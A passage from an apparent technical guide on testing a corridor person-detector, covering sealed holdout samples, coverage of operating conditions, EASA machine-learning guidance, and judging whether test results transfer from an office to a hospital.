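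### Sealed samples, fresh images and waivers

To quote a miss rate, the firm needs to measure it on images that the engineers haven't used. When it collects images for a test, it can collect twice as many and set aside a random half that the engineers never see. This requires another 1,200 labelled images for the twelve tests. If the repaired detector misses 2 of the 100 images in the box test and 3 of the 100 set aside, the repair probably worked. If it misses 11 of those set aside, the engineers mostly fitted the detector to the test images.

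*The Generic Holdout* (2018) recommends revealing only whether a model passed such a test. But even a pass or fail gives developers some information. After H versions there are 2^H possible sequences of passes and fails, and each could lead the developers to a different next model. Renggli and colleagues therefore calculate the number of images as

n = (ln 2^H + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

where ε is the acceptable error in the measured accuracy and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The table uses 32 versions, an error of 5 percentage points and a δ of 1 in 10,000.

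| Use of the sealed images | Images needed |
|---|---|
| Developers never learn the results | 2,536 |
| Developers learn whether each version passed | 6,279 |
| As above, but the firm replaces the images after the first pass | 2,536 per set |
| New images for every version | about 81,000 |

At two seconds per label, 6,279 yes-or-no labels take about three and a half hours, though drawing boxes takes much longer. The firm could never film thousands of people kneeling at floor sockets, so it should open the sealed samples only for versions it intends to release. If a version fails, Zhang, Wu and Qian require new data for the next attempt, because the engineers will know the result when they make the repair. The firm can add the opened sample to its ordinary tests or use it for training.

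Fresh images also need fewer labels if the firm only wants to compare two versions. An image on which both versions give the same answer doesn't affect the difference between their scores, so nobody has to label it. When two versions disagree on at most 10 percent of images, Renggli and colleagues need 2,188 labels per new version to measure the change in accuracy to within one point. The firm could run both detectors on each month's footage and label only the disagreements. It would find many new failures, but none of the people both versions miss.

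The firm will keep adding tests as complaints come in. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for developing AI agents, turns each failure in use into a permanent test. Developers can retire an obsolete test only after a formal review and may never drop one to get a version through. But adding tests makes the whole suite harder to pass. If the firm's suite grows from 12 to 24 tests of 100 images, with five errors allowed in each, the chance that a detector with a 2 percent error rate passes all of them falls from 83 to 69 percent. Adding tests also means that old and new results are no longer comparable. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), the success rate of a language-model application fell over 38 test runs, mainly because the suite had grown from 59 to 133 scenarios and become harder. The firm should therefore retest the current release whenever it changes the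 suite.

Releasing a version that failed a test is sometimes the right decision. A candidate might miss 6 people in plain clothes, one more than the rule allows, but find 8 people sitting still whom the current release misses. The firm can waive the failure if it keeps the limit at five and records the result, the six images, the reason, who approved the waiver and when it expires. If the same test needs a waiver at every release, the firm should stop telling customers that the detector meets that requirement.

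## Measuring how much of the operating conditions the tests cover

The firm can add a test after every complaint and still have no image of a person sitting under night lighting. Each of its twelve tests covers one main condition, and everyone in the test for sitting people may have been filmed during the day. To find such gaps, the firm has to count how many of its images show each combination of conditions.

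### Factors and levels

The firm first rewrites its operating conditions as *factors*, such as distance, and divides each factor into a few *levels*.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Distance | Under 4 m; 4 to 7 m; 7 to 11 m; 11 to 15 m |
| Lighting | Ceiling lamps; dimmed night lighting; soft daylight; low sun through the end window |
| Posture | Walking; standing; sitting; kneeling or crouching |
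| View | Front; back; side; almost directly overhead |
| Concealment | None; door frame; trolley; large box |
| Clothing | Dark; light; bright or patterned; the colour of the wall |

These factors describe images with a person in them. The tests of absence need a separate list of factors, such as the objects on the wall.

An annotator then records the level of every factor for each image. With six factors of four levels each, there are 4^6 = 4,096 full combinations, and each image shows one of them. That number grows quickly as factors are added, so testers often count smaller combinations, such as pairs. A pair is one level of one factor together with one level of another, such as "sitting" and "night lighting". There are 15 ways to choose two factors from six, and each choice gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, so there are 240 pairs in total. If the firm's images contain 228 of them, the pairwise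 coverage is 95 percent, and the firm can then film scenes that show the missing 12.

| What the images must contain | Number | Lower limit on images | Images needed for 300 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every level | 24 | 4 | 1,200 |
| Every pair | 240 | 16 | 4,800 |
| Every triple | 1,280 | 64 | 19,200 |
| Every full combination | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1,228,800 |

Covering every pair takes at least 16 images, because distance and lighting alone make 16 pairs and each image shows only one of them. Sixteen images aren't quite enough for all six factors, though. Each image shows 15 pairs, one for each choice of two factors, so 16 images could cover all 240 pairs only if no pair appeared twice. Every level would then appear in exactly four images, and each image would share its distance with three others, its lighting with three different ones, and so on for the remaining factors. That requires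 18 other images, but there are only 15. The firm will therefore need a few more than 16. For triples, however, a design exists that covers them all with exactly 64 images.

The last column uses 300 images because 300 independent images without a miss put the miss rate below about 1 percent. Making that claim for every full combination would take about 1.2 million images, or more than 33 years of filming 100 people a day. Making it for every pair takes only 4,800 images, but the claim is weaker because it covers, for example, the average miss rate for people sitting under night lighting, across whatever distances and clothes the test contains.

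### Failures that need three factors

Pairwise coverage is a sensible goal if every failure can be caused by just one or two levels. There is some reason to assume this for ordinary software, because a programmer may mishandle a branch of the code that runs only when two particular settings occur together. A detector has no such branches, and its confidence score can fall a little with each difficulty, so it can miss an object when three difficulties occur together even if it detects the object under any two of them.

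Suppose the detector gives a person in good conditions a score of 0.9, and distance beyond 11 metres, night lighting and dark clothing each lower the score by 0.2. The firm keeps boxes that score 0.5 or more. With any two of these difficulties, the score is 0.5 and the detector still finds the person, but with all three the score falls to 0.3 and the detector misses them. Twenty images that cover every pair contain at most 400 of the 1,280 triples, so they could easily leave out this combination.

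An example from aviation gives another reason for doubt. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) studies VerticalCAS, an AI-based system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Suppose the other aircraft is flying level 800 feet above, the two will pass in 20 seconds, and the pilot is climbing at 2,400 feet per minute. The pilot will gain exactly 800 feet, so the aircraft are on course to collide. Halving any one of the three numbers would separate them by 400 feet. The situations where good advice matters most can therefore depend on three factors at once, although this example doesn't show that the system gives bad advice in them.

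The corridor firm does not need to rely on the assumption, because it can stage the 64 scenes that cover every triple. But one image of each triple is weak evidence, so the firm should film each scene five times, with a different person each time, which makes 320 images.

### Complete and representative test sets

A test set is *complete* if it contains every relevant combination, and *representative* if combinations appear in it about as often as they do in use. Suppose 10 percent of people in the corridors are more than 11 metres away, 2 percent are in low sun and 1 percent are kneeling. If these factors are independent, one person in 50,000 is kneeling in low sun more than 11 metres away. A random sample of 1,200 people will almost certainly not include that combination. If the firm stages examples of it and adds them to the test set, the set becomes more complete but less representative.

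Average accuracy depends on the mix of cases in the test set. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. It would score 94 percent on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 percent on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about three to four, its accuracy in use would be 90.7 percent. A tester could calculate that figure from either test set by weighting the results for cats and dogs, but only if they knew the ratio.

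Wiesbrock therefore objects to combinatorial test sets for learned systems, because without information about how often conditions occur, their results don't describe the place where the system will run. That is a good reason not to quote an average from the 320 staged images, but they can still be used to find faults, so the firm needs both the staged set and a random sample of footage.

### What Europe's aviation regulator requires

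The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, expects both properties. Its guidance on machine learning, a concept paper whose Issue 02 appeared in March 2024, sets objectives and lists "anticipated means of compliance", which are ways that EASA expects a developer to show that it has met them. Three of the expectations concern coverage directly:

- The test data should cover the whole of the operating conditions, "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness".
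- The developer should evaluate the trained model's performance with coverage of all pairs of operating parameters, and do so again after building the model into the product.
- Checks of the model's stability, which include its response to small disturbances such as sensor noise, should cover the whole of the operating conditions.

To measure completeness, EASA suggests dividing the space of operating parameters into boxes and counting the data points in each. To measure representativeness, it suggests statistical tests that compare the data with the expected distribution of a parameter such as altitude, time of day or image brightness. It also warns that such parameters may not describe images in enough depth, since nobody can codify every possible background.

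The three expectations above come from Issue 02, and the final versions of newer EASA documents could change them. In June, EASA (2026) opened a ten-week consultation on a proposed Issue 03, which adds techniques such as reinforcement learning and systems that may run without a human user present. In a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) still described Issue 03 as proposed. The paper also listed draft specifications from November 2025, which EASA wrote in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act.

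Issue 02 doesn't specify how many levels a parameter needs, how many images each box should hold or how close the distributions have to be. Several research groups have tried to fill in these details.

### Removing impossible combinations

The firm shouldn't count combinations that can't occur as gaps. Its camera sees a person from almost directly overhead only when that person is less than 4 metres away, so that view can't occur at the three greater distances. Excluding those cases removes 3 of the 240 pairs and 768 of the 4,096 full combinations, leaving 237 pairs and 3,328 full combinations. The firm should keep combinations that are rare but possible, such as a person kneeling behind a large box in low sun.

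Stefani and colleagues turned this step into a procedure and applied it to VerticalCAS. They divided the difference in altitude into 100 bins, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, the time until the aircraft pass into 60, and the system's previous advice into nine, which gave 55,296,000 combinations. They then held the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed and combined all nine kinds of previous advice into one, which reduced the total by 99.7 percent, to 192,000.

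Stefani and colleagues based the remaining cuts on physics. The pilot's aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or about 533 feet in ten seconds. If the aircraft will pass in ten seconds and their altitudes differ by more than 633 feet, they can't come within 100 feet of each other, so the researchers removed those combinations. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. That left 76,416 combinations, 60 percent fewer than before.

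The 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.36 percent. After the cuts, coverage fell to 2.62 percent, because the cuts removed more than two-thirds of the combinations the data had covered. Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, but the result shows why a test set shouldn't be judged by its size. The procedure also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulations.

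Some cuts are safer than others. The altitude limit removes encounters that can't become a near collision in the remaining time. Leaving out aircraft that are moving apart is riskier, because the system could advise the pilot to turn back towards the other aircraft, and a test without those encounters can't show whether it does. The largest reduction removed combinations that can occur, so even full coverage of the 76,416 would leave encounters with a climbing or descending intruder untested.

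Full coverage would also be only limited evidence of safety. Stefani and colleagues count a combination of conditions as covered once a single simulation falls within it, regardless of what the system did, and describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

### The two-stage check

In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) have engineers check whether the test data are representative before looking for missing combinations of parameter values. For each parameter, engineers choose a target distribution, preferably from real data, and compare the test data with it. If the two differ too much, the engineers collect more data and repeat the check.

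The team first tried the chi-squared test, which EASA names as an option. It rejected even a parameter whose distribution was almost exactly the intended one, because with so many rows a trivial difference is statistically significant. They turned instead to the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the data are from the target without growing with the number of rows:

D = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

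P(x) is level x's share of the target distribution, and Q(x) is its share of the data. D is zero if the two distributions are identical. The team's rule of thumb is that a value below 0.05 is excellent and a value of 0.5 or more is a failure.

Suppose the corridor footage shows 60 percent of people under ceiling lamps, 30 percent under night lighting, 8 percent in soft daylight and 2 percent in low sun. A staged set with 25 percent at each level has a D of 0.44, which the team would rate as poor. The set is complete for lighting, but it contains far too few people under ceiling lamps to be representative.

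The aircraft data had a similar problem. Altitude differences filled 89.65 percent of their bins but had a D of 1.04, a clear failure. Most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target was spread widely across 2,800 feet in either direction. The target was an assumption based on expert judgement, so the result shows a mismatch with that assumption and not necessarily with real flights.

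The same altitude data was rated good on a second measure, Cramér's V, with a value of 0.17. By the paper's formula, that value would mean that moving at most about 8 percent of the data to other bins would reproduce the target exactly. That seems unlikely, because the data is much more concentrated than the target. Several of the published values of V are about a tenth of what the corresponding values of D imply, which would happen if the calculation had also divided by the number of bins. The good rating is therefore probably a mistake.

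Another limitation of the check is that it examines one parameter at a time, so a test set could match the corridor's share of sitting people and its share of night images without containing anyone sitting at night. Filling gaps in the second stage can also undo the match to operating conditions from the first. For the aircraft, adding one row for each of the 74,415 missing combinations would enlarge the data by only about 4 percent. But if the corridor firm had 1,200 random images and added one for each full combination they lacked, rare scenes would make up most of its test set.

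### Modelling how often conditions occur

To weight its results correctly, the firm needs to know how often combinations of levels occur, not just how often each level does. If 30 percent of people appear at night and 5 percent are sitting, then 1.5 percent would be sitting at night, assuming the two are independent. But the people there at night may be mostly cleaners, who seldom sit down, so the true share could be lower.

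Recording a probability for each of thousands of combinations of conditions is impractical. Wiesbrock proposes that engineers specify only how common each level is and describe the important dependencies as simple functions, such as temperature rising in summer. An algorithm then calculates a full set of probabilities consistent with both. Engineers can use these probabilities to draw representative test cases, decide how many they need, reweight old results or check whether the training data are balanced. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on automatic trains, where a detector must find obstacles on the track.

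The results depend on the probability assigned to each condition. Suppose the corridor detector misses 3 percent of people by day and 15 percent at night. If the firm estimates that 10 percent of people appear at night, the overall miss rate is 4.2 percent, which meets a limit of 5 percent. If the true share is 30 percent, the miss rate is 6.6 percent. The firm should estimate these shares from footage and report the day and night miss rates separately so that a customer with more night workers can recalculate the total.

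### Deriving the conditions from data

Experts may not know the limits of the operating conditions in advance. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, distinguish the parameters and their ranges from the relations between parameters, such as how a car's speed limits how tightly it can turn. Experts can often write down the ranges, but some of the relations are almost impossible to define beforehand.

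Their method builds the conditions from recorded data:

1. It treats each recording as a point whose coordinates are the measured parameters.
2. It surrounds each point with a region of influence, which is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance.
3. For any new situation, it combines the influences as 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…, so two nearby points with influences of 0.6 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.
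4. It counts the situation as within the operating conditions if the result reaches a threshold.
5. If a situation that engineers have marked as outside scores too high, it shrinks the regions responsible.

Deriving the operating conditions from recordings could help the firm discover that people never walk through one part of the corridor because a cabinet stands there. But the result depends on what the cameras happened to record. If nobody knelt during the recording period, the method may place kneeling outside the operating conditions, and the lack of a kneeling test would no longer look like a gap. Coverage would also be high almost automatically if the test set came from the same recordings. The firm should compare the derived conditions with its written ones and investigate every difference.

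All of these counts require someone to label the conditions in each image. Six factors for 1,200 images make 7,200 labels, which a person can handle, but months of footage would need software. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) built such a tool, *SCOUT*, for self-driving vehicles. They started from a list of 95 kinds of traffic conflict, such as a driver turning across another's path. People labelled a small set of scenes, the team used those to train a large vision-language model, and that model labelled many more. A small model then learned to predict the labels from features that the vehicle's software already computes. The small model takes little compute to run, but its labels can be wrong, which can hide a gap in the tests. If it labels a crouching person as sitting, the firm may believe that it has covered a pair of conditions it has never filmed.

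### Coverage inside the network

Another approach measures activity inside the detector rather than conditions in the corridor. A neural network consists of many small units, often called neurons, each of which produces a number for every image. *Neuron coverage*, which the testing tool DeepXplore made popular, is the share of neurons whose number exceeds a set threshold for at least one test image. Programmers use a similar measure, the share of a program's statements that run during testing. Neuron coverage is attractive because nobody has to list factors or label images.

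But raising neuron coverage doesn't necessarily find more faults. A very simple person detector might have two units, one that responds to upright shapes and one that responds to hanging fabric. A picture of a standing person activates the first, a picture of a coat on a hook activates the second, and the detector gets both right. Those two pictures bring neuron coverage to 100 percent without finding a fault. A kneeling person activates neither unit, and the detector misses him, but adding his picture to the test can't raise coverage. In a larger network, a picture of a patterned carpet might raise coverage even if the detector makes no mistakes on carpets.

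Later measures set more demanding targets. Wiesbrock describes one that is based on how strongly a unit responds relative to its neighbours, and another that tests how the network builds complex features from simple ones. In Wiesbrock's view, such measures can point to systematic errors but can't establish that a system works well enough in use.

Stefani and colleagues still defend a limited role for coverage of the network's internal representation, because a network may represent two very different situations almost identically, or two similar ones very differently. They regard it as complementary to coverage of operating conditions. The corridor firm could use the internal measure to choose which unlabelled images to examine next, but it has no good reason to include neuron coverage in a pass rule.

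### Variation within levels and unlisted factors

Any count of levels treats all images within a level as interchangeable. The firm's greatest distance level runs from 11 to 15 metres. A standing person who appears 47 pixels tall at 15 metres appears about 64 pixels tall at 11, so a test set filmed entirely at 11 metres would cover the level without showing whether the detector finds people who appear smaller. Splitting every level in two would reduce this problem but raise the number of pairs from 240 to 960 and the number of full combinations from 4,096 to 262,144. The firm could instead divide only distance more finely, because detection depends so heavily on a person's size in the image.

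Finer levels don't help with a factor that nobody listed. The clothing levels omit reflective strips, which have caused some cars to miss pedestrians. The list also omits dust on the lens, the floor surface and whether the person uses a wheelchair. Suppose the firm's images cover all 237 pairs, and an engineer then adds the floor surface as a seventh factor with four levels. This creates 96 new pairs. If every image shows the same grey carpet, the test set covers only 24 of them, and coverage falls from 100 to 78 percent even though the images and the detector haven't changed.

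## Judging whether a pass holds in a different environment

A hospital now wants to buy the corridor system. Its corridors have polished floors instead of grey carpet, and far more people use them at night. The firm has tested the detector only in the office. Its sales staff tell the hospital that the two environments are similar, but nobody can check that claim until the firm defines "similar".

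By one testable definition, the two buildings are similar if every situation in the hospital belongs to a slice that the firm has already tested and, within each slice, the detector has the same miss rate in both buildings. The slices may occur in different proportions. The buildings could then be similar for a detector that ignores the floor and different for one that relies on it.

### The same slices in new proportions

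If both conditions hold, the firm can reweight its office results, as it did for day and night, to get the hospital's miss rate M without drawing a single box there:

M = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

Each w is the share of people in the hospital who fall into a slice, and each m is the miss rate for that slice in the office. Suppose the detector misses 1 percent of people in the light and 10 percent in the dark.

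| Building | Calculation | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Office, 90% in the light | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 | 1.9% |
| Hospital, 40% in the light | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 10 | 6.4% |
| Hospital, 5% untested, all of them found | 0.95 × 6.4 + 0.05 × 0 | 6.1% |
| Hospital, 5% untested, all of them missed | 0.95 × 6.4 + 0.05 × 100 | 11.1% |

The last two rows allow for people in a situation the firm never tested, such as lying on a stretcher. The detector might find all of them or none, so the firm can only conclude from the office tests that the miss rate is between 6.1 and 11.1 percent.

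New proportions can also magnify a measurement error. If the 10 percent comes from 10 misses among 100 people, the upper 95 percent bound on the miss rate in the dark is 16.4 percent. Using that bound raises the office's estimated miss rate from 1.9 to 2.5 percent and the hospital's from 6.4 to 10.2 percent. The firm should therefore film more people in the dark before it makes a promise to the hospital.

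There is some evidence that proportions matter this much in practice. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) grouped images by how easily a model might confuse them with other classes. Unfamiliar datasets contained more of the easily confused images, which was a major source of the models' lower accuracy on them.

### How two buildings can fail to be similar

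The first condition fails for stretchers because no slice includes them. The second condition can fail even if the slices keep their names. "Dark" in the office means dimmed ceiling lamps, but in the hospital it might mean small lamps near the floor that light people's legs and leave their heads in shadow. A different camera can change every slice. If the hospital's lens has a wider view, a person 15 metres away might appear 31 pixels tall instead of 47.

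The detector may also have learned to use something that accompanied people only in the office. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) uses pictures of faces to distinguish two ways this can happen. A model that has only seen black hair can become less sure of its answers when everyone's hair is grey. If hair colour was correlated with gender in the training pictures and the correlation is reversed in the test pictures, the model's answers can reverse too. The office carpet is like the black hair, since it appears in every image and the detector may depend on it. An open door would be like the hair colour that was correlated with gender. If office staff usually leave a door open when they step into the corridor, the detector may treat an open door as a sign of a person, but hospital doors may close by themselves.

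More images from the office wouldn't necessarily help. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves that the best possible model for one source of data can be nearly perfect on that source and still fail on another. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) cite a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied strongly on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Such a model can do well on test pictures from the same clinics, but in use it's supposed to examine spots before a doctor has marked them.

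### Accuracy on a rebuilt test set

Even a careful attempt to recreate the same environment can fail. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, gave paid workers nearly the same instructions, and selected 10,000 images. Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model on the old test set dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 percent.

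Chance can't explain the drop in accuracy on the new test set, because with 10,000 images it would move a score by only about one point. Overfitting to the old test set is also unlikely to be the main cause. If it were, the newest models should have lost the most, but each extra point of accuracy on the old set came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one.

Recht and colleagues suspected small differences in how people had selected the images. At least ten workers had judged whether each candidate photograph showed the object, so the team could make three test sets with different levels of agreement. On the set with 73 percent average agreement, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. It was 3.2 points lower at 85 percent agreement and 2.1 points higher at 93 percent. The team had removed wrongly labelled images from all three sets.

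The corridor firm could easily create a similar difference by accident. If its office labellers throw away blurred frames and its hospital labellers keep them, the detector will appear to do worse in the hospital even if the two buildings are equally hard for it. The firm needs to apply one written selection rule at both sites.

### Rankings across settings

These classifiers are old, but the way their scores moved together is still relevant. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of it, in which each classifier has a skill s and the images have an average difficulty μ with a spread of σ:

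accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose σ is 0 in both buildings, μ is 0 in the office, and two detectors find 98 and 95 percent of people there. Their skills are 2.05 and 1.64. If μ is 0.5 in the hospital, they will find 94 and 87 percent of people there, so both get much worse but the better one stays ahead. Recht and colleagues don't claim that this model is the true explanation.

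Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 trained models. For each pair of settings, they rescaled the accuracies, plotted accuracy in the new setting against accuracy in the old one, and used R² to measure how closely the models followed a straight line. R² is 1 when every model lies exactly on the line.

| Old and new setting | Models | R² |
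|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and its rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 and from 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras and other wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| The same cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The wildlife cameras are the closest match to the corridor because they are fixed in place and differ in angle, lighting and background. They also show a weaker relation than the other pairs. For tissue samples from a hospital outside the training data, the relation largely broke down. Models that recognised tumours with 95 percent accuracy in the old hospitals scored from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent in the new one. Differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue accounted for much of the shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that when models memorise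 wrong labels and the data contain irrelevant features, the relation can become negative, so that models that do better in the old setting do worse in the new one.

A strong relation would help the firm choose between two detectors for the hospital. But the firm still wouldn't know how many people either one would miss, because finding where the line lies requires testing several models on labelled images from the new setting.

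### Models with equal test scores

The relation is also least useful when candidates have almost the same score, as successive versions of one detector usually do. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the old setting but behave differently elsewhere.

They illustrate this with a model of an epidemic. At the start, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.3 a day when β = 0.5 and D = 5, and also when β = 0.4 and D = 10. Both versions fit the early cases equally well, so no amount of early case data can show which is right. But at the peak, about 23 percent of the population is infectious in the first version and about 40 percent in the second.

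D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They made 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genes and personal details, all of which did about equally well on British test subjects. A model's rank on that test was only weakly correlated (0.135) with its rank on people from other backgrounds. They also trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting values. The copies scored within a fraction of a point of one another on ImageNet, but their results on stress tests depended on the starting values.

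Underspecification is a different problem from the surgical ink. If the training pictures make a shortcut unavoidable, every version will probably learn it, so testing one version in the hospital would expose it for all of them. With underspecification, version 8 of the corridor detector might work well in the hospital and version 9 badly, even though both passed the same twelve tests in the office. A hospital that had accepted version 8 would still have to test version 9 on site.

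### Current detectors and vision-language models

Newer models still have these problems. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that image classifiers that are more accurate on ordinary pictures still tend to be more accurate on altered ones. Larger models lost less accuracy on the altered pictures, but their higher accuracy on ordinary pictures explained the difference.

A detector that scores higher than another on a familiar test can score lower on an unfamiliar one. *RT-DETR-World* (2026) compares detectors on COCO, a standard set of photographs, and on COCO-O, which shows the same kinds of object in forms such as paintings, cartoons and sketches. The small version of RT-DETR-World scored 3.0 points lower than a rival on COCO but 7.6 points higher on COCO-O. A buyer who looked only at the COCO scores would have chosen the rival.

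Cartoons look very different from hospital corridors. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) studied a change much closer to the firm's problem, the same object against a different background. They took 1,079 photographs with one labelled object each and replaced the background with scenes that ranged from very unusual to very typical for that object. They then tested five detectors, including the recent YOLO26, RF-DETR and D-FINE.

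The number of missed objects rose by 90 percent for the least affected detector, 227 percent for the most affected, and 152 to 184 percent for the three recent detectors. False alarms fell by 33 to 61 percent, so a firm that ran only its tests of absence in the new building could conclude that the detector had improved. Average precision fell by only 7 to 22 percent, which greatly understated the increase in misses. A pass rule for the hospital should therefore limit the miss rate directly.

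Pasting an object onto a new background can leave traces that confuse a detector. To rule out these traces as the only cause of missed detections, Zlotnikov and colleagues also sorted more than 36,000 objects in unaltered photographs by how typical the scene was. Compared with the middle fifth, the detectors missed 29 to 66 percent more objects in the least typical fifth and 8 to 23 percent more in the most typical fifth, so a more typical scene doesn't always help.

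Varied training images can reduce the problem. Zlotnikov and colleagues added about 11,000 altered pictures to YOLO's training set, an increase of 9 percent. Depending on the kind of alteration, the retrained versions missed 9 to 21 percent fewer objects in ordinary photographs. The corridor firm could vary its training images by showing its office workers on other floors and in front of other walls, but the retrained detector would still need testing in the hospital.

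Passing a suite of hard cases from the office may not show that a detector will work in a different environment. *OODBench* (2026) measured how much the scores of large vision-language models dropped on hard but familiar pictures and on unfamiliar ones. The drops on different samples of hard pictures had correlations above 0.9 with each other, but the drops on hard and unfamiliar pictures had a correlation of −0.65, meaning that the models that coped best with hard familiar pictures tended to lose more on unfamiliar ones.

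### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labelling takes time, so the firm might prefer to run the detector on unlabelled hospital footage and judge its performance from the output. This can't work without an assumption. Suppose the detector reports nobody in 100 frames that show a pile of blankets on a bed. It has made 100 misses if a patient lies under the blankets in every frame, and none if the beds are empty. The frames and the detector's scores could be the same in both cases, so no calculation from them alone can determine which case is true.

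The simplest estimator averages the confidence scores. If 1,000 boxes have an average score of 0.9, it predicts that 900 are correct. This estimate is reliable only if the scores are calibrated in the hospital, and many detectors aren't calibrated even where they were developed. The average also leaves out everyone for whom the detector produced no box.

Other estimators compare two models and treat disagreement as a sign of error. Suppose two models each judge whether a frame shows a person, and they disagree on 9.5 percent of frames. If they have the same error rate and err independently, each is wrong 5 percent of the time. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.6, as in the experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues, the same disagreement means each is wrong nearly 14 percent of the time. We can't tell from the unlabelled frames which correlation is right.

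Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, estimate a detector's average precision from the many overlapping candidate boxes it generates before discarding most of them. If a confident box has many confident candidates around it, the detector has probably found a real object, but many similar candidates around an unconfident box may mean it is repeating a mistake. The team damaged labelled datasets with noise, blur, fog and other effects, fitted a formula linking these signs to the known average precision, and applied it to a dataset left out of the fitting.

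They did this for pedestrians with nine datasets and four detectors. The typical error was about 3.6 points of average precision, compared with 6.0 when averaging the confidence scores. That is accurate enough to help a developer decide which of twenty buildings to examine first. But the formula assumes that the signs mean the same in the new building as in the labelled datasets, and it estimates average precision instead of the miss rate.

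The results of Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest a further weakness in Yoo and colleagues' formula. In the least typical scenes, the detectors were 22.5 percent less likely to produce any adequate candidate box for the object, while the confidence of the boxes they did produce fell by only 3.3 percent. A person with no candidate box leaves no direct trace in the output, so the formula can account for such misses only if they tend to accompany changes in the remaining boxes.

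The firm could also measure how unfamiliar the hospital's images are to the detector. Lohn points out that you can recognise an image as unfamiliar without knowing how the model will behave on it. Lohn also argues that performance tends to fall gradually as inputs become less familiar, so there may be no clear boundary. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested whether familiarity was related to accuracy, using radar images and 50 trained copies of a model. The share of new images that a copy treated as familiar was significantly related to its accuracy on only one of the datasets. More accurate classifiers aren't necessarily better at recognising unfamiliar images either. Among the 56 models in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), this ability declined very slightly once accuracy rose above that of a standard model.

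### Verifying the system, then checking the assumptions

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose to write the assumption down and test it with labelled data. Their method covers the whole system, including whatever acts on the vision model's answers:

1. In the old environment, engineers divide the possible situations into small cells and measure how often the vision model gives each answer in each cell. Because the data are limited, they record a range for each frequency.
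2. A program calculates the lowest probability that the system meets its safety requirement, for any frequencies within those ranges.
3. Engineers collect labelled data in the new environment and calculate how probable it is that the frequencies there also lie within the ranges.

The result combines a confidence level with a minimum success rate. For example, the engineers might be 70 percent confident that the system will succeed at least 58 percent of the time in the new environment. Wider ranges raise the confidence but lower the success rate they can promise.

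Peper and colleagues tried this on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target using noisy estimates of the target's position. In four trials where the environment hadn't changed, the confidence was 65 to 78 percent. In ten trials with a large change, the confidence was zero, and the vehicle reached the target only 2.5 to 50.5 percent of the time. The two groups separated cleanly, but Peper and colleagues left out milder changes because they couldn't classify them conclusively. The difference between an office and a hospital may well be one of these milder changes. The confidence is also a median over all cells, so the ranges could be wrong in many cells without lowering it much.

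The engineers also have to choose cells within which the detector behaves consistently. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this requirement by estimating how detection changes inside each cell, for instance as a car gets closer to an obstacle. In tests of emergency braking in a driving simulator with the detector YOLO11, the method's safety estimates were conservative, unlike those of simpler methods.

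For the corridor lights, the most dangerous assumption in Peper and colleagues' model is that each step brings a new random disturbance, independent of the earlier ones. If a detector misses a person in 10 percent of frames and each miss is independent, the chance of missing that person in all ten frames taken a minute apart is one in 10 billion. The calculation would therefore understate the chance of repeatedly missing someone sitting still at the far end, whom the detector may miss every time. The firm would have to add "missed in the previous frame" to the description of each situation and measure how often misses persist.

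### A labelled sample from the hospital

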